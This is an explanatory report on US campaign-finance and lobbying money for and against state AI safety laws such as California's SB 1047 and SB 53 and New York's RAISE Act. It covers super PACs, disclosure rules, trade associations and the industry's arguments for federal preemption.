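# Scrutiny of industry money against AI safety regulation, compared with scrutiny of safety philanthropy

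## The two sides, their money and the disclosure rules

Since 2023, American technology companies, investors and philanthropists have spent large sums on a political dispute over how governments should regulate the most capable AI models. Venture capital firms, technology executives and Meta have funded lobbying and election spending against many of the proposed rules, especially state rules. Foundations, wealthy donors and one leading AI developer, Anthropic, have funded research groups and advocates that favor such rules, and donors on this side have also funded election spending. Journalists, watchdog groups and politicians have investigated both sets of donors. How much they could find out depended heavily on the kind of organization the money went through, because US law requires public disclosure of gifts to some kinds but not others.

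Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leading figures gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on money in politics, treats this as one industry's campaign, but the total includes donations from OpenAI's president and from Anthropic, which went to rival groups with opposing views on state AI laws.

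### What the laws ask of developers

AI safety regulation here means laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess, disclose or limit serious risks. California came first, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. The bill covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been taken to court over certain grave harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

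Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a survey of state laws by Center Forward (2026). It applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowing employees. It sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and does not let California stop a release.

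New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same pattern, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the comparison of state laws in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The legislature had passed a stronger bill, but Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken its reporting duties and penalties before she signed it, which brought the law closer to California's. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315, which adds independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed the state bills through June 2026 and found that the toughest had failed and that the ones that became law mirrored what the industry already did. The cost of complying with any one of these laws is therefore modest for the large developers, and the fight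 has mostly been about future laws and whether states may pass them at all.

### The attempts to override the states

Preemption is the legal term for a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans in Congress first tried it in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which they put in that summer's budget bill. A compromise cut the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language by November. Party leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill but gave up. The news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate Majority Leader John Thune as saying that "both sides are kind of dug in."

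President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since, arguing that no president or agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

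On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a list of seven legislative priorities, which Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes as part of a wider effort to replace state rules with federal ones. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In exchange for barring states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, it would have copied much of SB 53 into federal law and added outside auditors. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum judged that the ban would most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill, the same laws the draft imitated. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported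 a complaint from at least one safety group that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its preemption clause was narrower, but the sponsors' summary, relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), still presents uniform national standards as the solution to a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of another version, with the full text to follow.

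As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law preempting state AI safety rules, and SB 53 is in force. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mix of state laws to last but think a federal standard has become possible.

### What the two sides say they want, and who pays them

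The donors do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. The biggest fund on the industry side is Leading the Future, a political committee founded in August 2025. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" and denied that it opposes state laws in principle, pointing to its support for the RAISE Act. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) notes that this support came after the law had been weakened. The group still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had pushed the stronger version. Vlasto's account is broadly consistent with that spending, because Leading the Future accepts disclosure rules at about California's level and tries to defeat politicians who want more.

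Its main opponent, Public First Action, defends state laws and has fought preemption. But its head, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if the federal government first produced a comprehensive approach. The two groups therefore disagree about whether federal rules should come before preemption and how strong those rules should be. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise has said that overriding state laws will be the foundation of any Republican bill, while Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says people in both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing."

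On the industry side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI start-ups, pays for its own lobbying and is one of the largest donors to the political committee Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has given his own money to the same committee. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses company funds to run separate committees aimed at state elections.

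On the safety side, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million. A spokesman for the group told CNBC that the money may only be used to educate the public on AI policy, not for political purposes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest source of grants for AI safety research, fellowships and advocacy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, relies largely on a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

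### How the law came to allow it

An individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle, and companies may not give to candidates at all. These long-standing limits still apply, but the law on spending made independently of candidates changed in 2010.

Until 2010, companies and unions could not use their own funds for independent expenditures, which are ads or other messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. In January of that year, the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The majority reasoned that money spent independently of a candidate does not buy favors from that candidate. In March, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* and concluded that the government has no grounds to limit gifts to groups that only spend independently.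 Such groups became known as super PACs. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) explains that they resulted from both rulings, although *Citizens United* usually gets the credit or the blame.

Neither ruling ended disclosure requirements, which courts have generally upheld. Gaps remain because Congress has not passed a law to close them. The DISCLOSE Act, which would have exposed more of the donors behind independent spending, passed the House in June 2010 by 219 votes to 206 but twice fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Its supporters have repeatedly reintroduced it in later Congresses without success.

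The arrangement also depends on super PACs operating independently of candidates, a requirement that has weakened somewhat. In recent decisions, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing and on text messages that ask for donations, according to Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025).

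### Six ways to pay

Donors on both sides choose among the same six vehicles. The table gives the federal rules, except in the row on state elections, which gives California's rules as an example because every state's differ.

| Vehicle | Who may pay | What the public learns | Who receives the filing | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Any company or group | Client, lobbyists, bills and total cost, but not the position taken | Congress | 20 days after each quarter |
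| Trade association | Member companies | The association's lobbying total; seldom which member wanted what | Congress; the tax agency (IRS) | Lobbying: 20 days after each quarter. Tax return: up to 10½ months after the year ends |
| Super PAC | People, companies, unions and nonprofits, without limit | Every donor of more than $200 a year, and all spending | FEC | Large ad purchases: 24 or 48 hours. Donors: weeks, or up to seven months in a non-election year |
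| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Almost anyone, without limit | Election ads and yearly totals; rarely donors | FEC for election ads; IRS | Large ad purchases: 24 or 48 hours. Tax return: up to 10½ months after the year ends |
| Company treasury in state elections (California) | The company itself | Company, recipient and amount | California Secretary of State | 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 90 days |
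| Foundation grant | A private foundation, but never to a campaign | Recipient, amount and purpose, plus the foundation's own donors | IRS | Up to 10½ months after the year ends |

The short deadlines for ads in the table depend on the date. A group that spends $10,000 or more on a race must tell the FEC within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. As the compliance firm MultiState points out, super PACs may not take money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, but almost no other limits on donors remain.

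Section 501(c)(4) of the tax code covers "social welfare" groups. They may lobby freely and may also spend on elections, as long as politics is not their primary purpose. The law firm Genova Burns notes that the same condition applies to trade associations, which fall under section 501(c)(6). Because such groups can usually keep their donors private, people call the ones that spend on elections dark money groups. Until May 2020, these groups generally had to report their large donors to the IRS in confidence, but a rule change that month let them keep the names in their own files unless the agency asks for them.

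Election law generally covers only ads that mention candidates or elections, so a good deal of political advertising falls outside it. A nonprofit can spend millions telling voters that state AI laws help China, or that AI companies endanger children, and file nothing with the FEC as long as it doesn't mention candidates.

Private foundations face stricter disclosure rules. In a 2012 chart of the rules, the League of Women Voters noted that charities keep their contributors private "except in case of private foundations." A private foundation's tax return also lists each grant it made, so its grants are slow to become public but easy to trace once they do. The money can still become hard to trace after that, because a charity that receives a grant need not tell the public which donor's money paid for which report or fellowship.

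### One million dollars by two routes

A donor might give a super PAC $1 million on September 1, 2026, to spend on a House race that November. The super PAC must list her name, address, employer and gift in a report due by October 20 at the latest, so a voter can look her up on the FEC's website two weeks before election day. But the last report before the election covers gifts only through October 14. If she gave on October 20 instead, her name would not come out until December 3, a month after the vote, even though the ads she paid for would show up within a day or two under the super PAC's name.

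Now she gives the $1 million to a 501(c)(4) instead, and two weeks later the nonprofit gives $1 million to the same super PAC. The super PAC truthfully reports the nonprofit as its donor. A voter finds a name like "Americans for Tomorrow" and can't trace the money any further. The nonprofit's 2026 tax return, which may not appear until November 2027, will show the payment to the super PAC and the year's total income, but not her name.

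The second route has some obstacles. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, so she may not tell the nonprofit to pass her check along, though no public document would prove that she had. The nonprofit also can't have politics as its primary purpose. Lawyers commonly take this to mean that politics must make up less than half its spending, so to pass on her million it must spend at least another million on something else. Since a court ruling took effect in September 2018, nonprofits that make independent expenditures have had to name more of the donors who gave over $200 to further them. The nonprofit can avoid that rule by giving the money to a super PAC instead of buying the ads itself.

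Both AI networks include super PACs and nonprofits, but they differ in which kind of group receives their largest gifts. Leading the Future receives them as a super PAC, and FEC filings name the donors. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its own. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) and does not disclose its donors, CNBC reports, so the public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift because Anthropic announced it. Donors to the industry's main election fund are therefore easier to trace than donors to the safety side's. CNBC's figure of more than $200 million raised by the two networks relies on what the groups themselves said, and Public First Action has no public donor list against which to check it.

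### The crypto model

The plan for spending money this way came from the cryptocurrency industry. In the 2024 elections, cryptocurrency companies financed a super PAC called Fairshake, with one affiliate for Democrats and one for Republicans. The usual estimate is that Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on races. CNBC puts their 2024 spending at $200 million, which is closer to what they raised.

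Fairshake opposed a few candidates to intimidate legislators and supported many more to win goodwill. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry, in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million in Ohio to unseat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for crypto bills. Both lost. Its ads mostly left crypto out and attacked or praised candidates on issues local voters cared about. It gave much smaller amounts of help to dozens of candidates in both parties, most of them likely to win anyway. A legislator weighing a crypto bill in 2025 could then expect support for voting yes and had seen that voting no might bring heavy spending against them. Congress passed a law that year on stablecoins, digital coins pegged to the dollar.

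It is hard to say how much of this Fairshake caused. A fund that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its ads persuade anyone. Porter was already running behind, Ohio voted for Trump by eleven points, and the new president had campaigned as a supporter of crypto. But this model of political spending can work even if the ads didn't decide those races, as long as politicians believe they might have.

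Leading the Future's founders plainly thought Fairshake's method was worth copying. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman, and the new committee likewise set up one arm for each party. By February, when Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the plan, Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders had put in $50 million. Crypto had faced no rival fund of any size in 2024, but Leading the Future faced Public First Action, to which Anthropic announced a gift that same month.

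## Trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying against AI bills

Technology companies lobbied against AI bills well before Leading the Future started raising election money. Trade associations did much of this lobbying for their members. Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned under its own name, and its claims about California's SB 1047 were specific enough for critics to check against the bill's text.

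### How an association opposes a bill

Companies in a trade association pay dues into a common budget for staff, outside lobbyists and publicity. The members decide the association's positions among themselves, usually in private. A company that doesn't want to attack a safety bill in public can leave that to the association and truthfully say it has taken no position of its own.

A trade association's first visible step in lobbying on a bill is usually a letter to whoever controls the bill at the time. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents investment firms, wrote two letters against SB 1047. On August 6, 2024, it wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee where the bill was waiting. It said that it shared the goal of safe AI but that the bill could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. After the legislature passed the bill, NVCA wrote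 to Governor Newsom on September 12, 2024 to ask for a veto. Associations that send such letters also appear on the list of supporters and opponents that committee staff publish with their analysis of a bill, which doesn't name the associations' members.

At hearings in California, a committee chair typically allows each side two main witnesses, who get a few minutes each. Everyone else may state only a name, an organization and a position. An association's lobbyist can take one of the main slots and speak for dozens of companies, none of which has to appear.

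Associations also take their case to the public. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress published a web page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that quotes engineers, founders and academics who disliked the bill. In New York, a coalition called the American Innovators Network published *Stop the RAISE Act*, a page that asked people to help stop the bill and to leave a phone number for calls and texts. The page's disclosure line reads "Paid for by American Innovators Network" and does not mention that a California venture capital firm was one of the network's backers.

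### Who is behind the names

The best-known associations in these fights draw on overlapping sets of companies.

| Association | Backers | Position on AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies; Amazon, Facebook and Google were among the first in 2021 | Against SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| TechNet | Technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI | Against SB 1047 and SB 53 |
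| NetChoice | Internet companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta | For the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Thousands of California businesses in many industries | Against SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| AI Alliance | IBM and Meta, which founded it in 2023; start-ups and universities also belong | Against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Anyscale, Exowatt, Scale AI and Sourcegraph | Against the RAISE Act; for the moratorium |

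A trade association's members are usually easy to look up, but a membership list doesn't show what each company pays or which companies asked for a particular letter. Federal lobbying law requires an association to name any organization that pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward its lobbying and actively helps direct it. In most cases, the association doesn't have to do this if its public website already lists the organization as a member.

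City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) identified Andreessen Horowitz as a member of the American Innovators Network when the network began its New York campaign that June. The network's statement on federal policy, *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, lists its six partners but not their contributions. The network presents itself as the voice of start-ups, but one partner, the data company Scale AI, sold a 49 percent stake to Meta for more than $14 billion in June 2025.

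The AI Alliance has a narrower interest in defending open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta and IBM have both released such models. The AI Alliance told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE Act would effectively block the release of the most advanced open-source models in the state by making developers liable for later uses they could not control. University researchers with no product to protect have made the same argument, so Meta's interest is a reason to check the claim against the bill but doesn't refute it.

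### The "Little Tech" argument

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which calls start-ups "Little Tech", argues that AI safety laws hurt them most. Testing, audits and legal advice cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a giant can afford them and a young company may not be able to. As a result, the firm says, investors put less money into new companies, and established ones face less competition. It adds that start-ups often build on open-source models, which developers may stop releasing if the law holds them responsible for how others use them. It therefore wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. The firm's *Who Regulates AI?* extends the argument to the number of state bills, which it puts at more than 1,000 in one year, because each new set of rules means more paperwork.

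Lawmakers can address much of the cost problem by exempting small developers, and SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all had thresholds meant to do that. The open-source problem is harder to solve this way, because an exempt start-up could still lose access to a model if the large company that made it decided releasing it was too risky.

On its website, Andreessen Horowitz describes advocates of AI regulation as "baptists and bootleggers," a phrase economists use for alliances like the one behind bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers for profit. The firm argues that sincere people who fear AI are working alongside companies that want to keep out competitors, and says it built its own political program to protect the newcomers. But it has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen has long sat on Meta's board,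 so the firm also stands to gain when some of the largest AI companies do well.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported in June 2024 that groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, while partners at Andreessen Horowitz and other start-up figures had become vocal only in the previous month. By then, the state Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1.

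Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups, organized a letter to two Assembly committee chairs warning that the bill could "threaten the vibrancy of California's technology economy," according to a Sacramento newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, counted more than 140 start-ups among the signatories. Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website, made its case on its podcast and urged voters to contact their representatives. It also hired a lobbyist who was a close adviser to Newsom, according to Lovely's highly critical article *Lies and deception*.

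The bill's author, Scott Wiener (2024), answered both firms in a public letter on July 1, accusing them of "highly inflammatory distortions" and complaining that neither had sent him detailed proposals. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024) a few days later. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on August 2 with 14 pages that cited the bill section by section (Andreessen Horowitz 2024). In September the Brookings Institution published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which checked the opponents' claims.

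Wiener said the bill left out start-ups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy replied that start-ups' training costs "routinely exceed this threshold," but as evidence he cited the sums start-ups had raised from investors, not the cost of training one model. He also said the law would apply to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for a special purpose), regardless of cost. Brookings found that he had misread the definition of "developer." The bill's duties applied to developers, and fine-tuning made a company a developer only if it used an enormous amount of computing power.

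Ramaswamy's forecast that the law would soon cover many more companies has a similar flaw. He counted at least three existing models above a threshold of 3×10^25 computing operations, but in the section he cited, that figure applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. A model trained from scratch had to reach 10^26 operations as well as the $100 million cost, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model had been trained with that much computing power. Ramaswamy did have a point about the future, because the bill let a new state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, with few limits on how.

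Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." This was false. The bill made companies certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, and perjury in California requires a person to state something they know is untrue. Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful, warning in a published interview that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could lead to jail for perjury, which is close to what the bill allowed. Ramaswamy also objected that executives would have to swear to predictions about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the documents less useful. Wiener replied that a wrong prediction made in good faith is not perjury, which answers the criminal threat but does not address the objection about cautious lawyers.

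The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Critics said that nobody could do this for an open-source model already running on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear." The text was still unclear because, as Ramaswamy pointed out, it applied the condition about control to modified versions and copies of a model but not to the covered model itself. Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous, and the legislature fixed it in the final amendments.

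Wiener also described his own bill too favorably when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill at that stage let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The final amendments removed most of that power at Anthropic's request, and Brookings thought this significantly weakened the bill.

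The two sides never agreed on whether companies could escape the law by leaving California. Wiener said it would apply to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy answered that the text contained no such condition, and that courts would therefore presume the law did not apply outside California.

The campaign had some effect on the bill's text. Brookings concluded that legislators changed several provisions partly to calm fears that rested on misreadings. They replaced the perjury penalty with a civil one and lowered the standard of safety from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." The campaign's effect on the veto is less clear. Newsom publicly objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models, which is nearly the opposite of the firm's main argument, that it would catch small companies. He may have had other reasons, though, and the firm had a lobbyist close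 to him.

### After the veto

In December 2024 Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had opposed SB 1047 most forcefully, said he no longer wanted venture capitalists to lead the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). But within six months the firm was backing the American Innovators Network in Albany and supporting a federal halt to state AI laws.

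The network used the start-up argument again in New York, warning on its action page that early-stage companies "could be forced to shut down." The page opposed several bills but mainly targeted the RAISE Act. The version of that act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, a sum few early-stage companies have ever had. On a second page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, the American Innovators Network asked readers to press Governor Hochul for a veto and argued that the rules would entrench the largest companies. Engine, another start-up group, asked her for a veto that August, according to its newsletter, *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025).

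After Hochul signed the weakened law, the network's director, Vanessa Day, was much milder. In American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, she said the group shared the law's intent and appreciated the changes made for small companies. Her remaining complaint was that New York had added to a "growing patchwork" of state rules. Federal preemption would address that complaint, but exempting start-ups from a state law does not.

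The network had already asked for a version of that in 2025, when it promised to mobilize supporters in all 50 states to write to their senators in favor of the moratorium Congress was debating. This achieved little, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. Preemption still became one of the dominant subjects of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

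In California, the associations also opposed SB 53, although its heaviest duties fell only on large companies. Anthropic publicly supported the bill this time, and it became law.

### What companies report spending

Federal lobbying reports give the best available figures for individual companies. The most recent full breakdown is in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which reviews the filings for April through June 2026. Issue One campaigns for limits on money in politics.

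| Organization | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | $60,000 |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists that quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. The two associations in the table spent far less than their largest members. A letter costs little to write, and its influence depends on how many companies it appears to represent.

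AI developers account for most of the recent growth in lobbying spending. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025). It spent $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026, when it again led the large technology companies, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million.

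The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found another jump in the third quarter of 2026. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The 23 percent increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's numbers for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two groups evidently counted differently, so comparing POGO's third-quarter total with Issue One's second-quarter total would exaggerate the rise.

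POGO also quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." The figures do not support that, since Anthropic, which favors state safety laws, has outspent OpenAI in both quarters this year for which separate figures are available. POGO itself noted that some companies want more oversight.

Bloomberg's analysts measure how much Washington lobbying firms earn from work on AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports almost $130 million for 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko's later story, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026), reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more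 than the supposed record, so the method must have changed between the two stories. Both show the total rising quickly.

These figures don't show how much anyone spent opposing AI safety rules, because each company reports a single quarterly total without dividing it by subject or position. Meta's total also covers privacy, online child safety, taxes and trade. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

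Federal reports also omit lobbying in the states, where most of the fights over safety bills took place. Companies disclose that lobbying separately in each state. Websites, podcasts and petitions that urge the public to contact legislators don't count as lobbying under the federal law. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can meet a senator without appearing in any report. Andreessen Horowitz files its own reports, but they would not show what it spent on its campaign website in 2024 or how much it gave the American Innovators Network.

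### Research on industry influence

Because much of this activity leaves no public record, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on 17 interviews with people who had observed it closely. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, as Wiener was introducing SB 1047. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers from a foundation, and four of the interviews were with people at European or British organizations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone at companies that develop general-purpose AI. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, a research institute whose AI work Open Philanthropy had helped fund.

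The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as meetings and dinners came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control over information in nine. Only four interviewees thought political donations were already important, though one of the others correctly expected them to become so.

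In interviews, a congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts thought the largest members had the most control. An expert at a research organization called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence," because governments tend to defer to it. If so, an association's letter helps a large member mainly by hiding disagreement among companies.

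Most of the experts interviewed worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as in Andreessen Horowitz's theory about bootleggers. One of them thought the theory made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, because that cost already kept newcomers out. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, meaning that it had bent policy to private ends at the public's expense, but many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

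The counts record how many experts mentioned a method, which doesn't show how often companies used it or whether it worked. The group excluded the developers' staff, so it may have been more likely than others to see undue influence. The interviews also predate every state law and super PAC in this dispute.

A larger study has appeared since, but it measured press coverage. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common, which fits the earlier finding about agenda-setting. However, journalists can see a public argument much more easily than a private meeting or a company's dues payment.

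## Leading the Future: who paid and what it bought

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted down in July 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. The super PAC Leading the Future formed on August 15, about six weeks after that vote. It grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane had helped launch Fairshake, the crypto industry's election fund, and McCune's firm was one of its largest donors.

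Two political consultants, one from each party, lead the group. Josh Vlasto came from Fairshake and had earlier worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Zac Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. They announced they would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three are the states whose legislatures have passed safety bills for the most capable AI models.

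### The case for one national rulebook

At its launch, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority," along with the politicians who support them. Vlasto and Moffatt said their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation." A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so it has to satisfy every state's laws at once, and the strictest or oddest law can end up governing the whole country. If that slows American companies, Chinese ones may overtake them. McCune warned that bad policy would put "America's economic strength and national security" at risk.

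The complaint about a patchwork is reasonable for AI law in general, because states have proposed hundreds of bills on subjects from hiring software to deepfakes. It is weaker for AI safety regulation, because California's and New York's laws are so alike that a company complying with one needs to do little more to comply with the other. It is also hard to see how such modest duties would give China the lead. Leading the Future has a better argument against stricter bills that states may pass later.

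Supporters of state laws told The Texas Tribune that states can act while Congress is gridlocked. The Washington news site NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The 2025 moratorium partly supports that charge, since it would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. The group later supported the weakened RAISE Act, which is a milder position than the moratorium.

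### The quarrel with the White House

The Wall Street Journal expected the group to mostly agree with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. But in October 2025, NBC News reported that White House officials were angry at the group and regarded it as a "slap in the face." They objected that AI money was paying a former Schumer aide and would help Democrats as well as Republicans in the elections for control of Congress.

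The disagreement was about method. The Fairshake model requires a fund to help both parties, because a fund that helps only one gives the other no reason to cooperate. Trump wanted to keep Republican majorities in Congress, and a Democrat friendly to AI companies would still count toward a Democratic majority.

Half of the network's election spending supported Republicans, and none opposed them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, puts the total at $37.6 million as of December 2026. Of that, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.6 million supported Democrats, and $8.2 million opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a primary. No public evidence shows whether the White House's anger influenced those choices.

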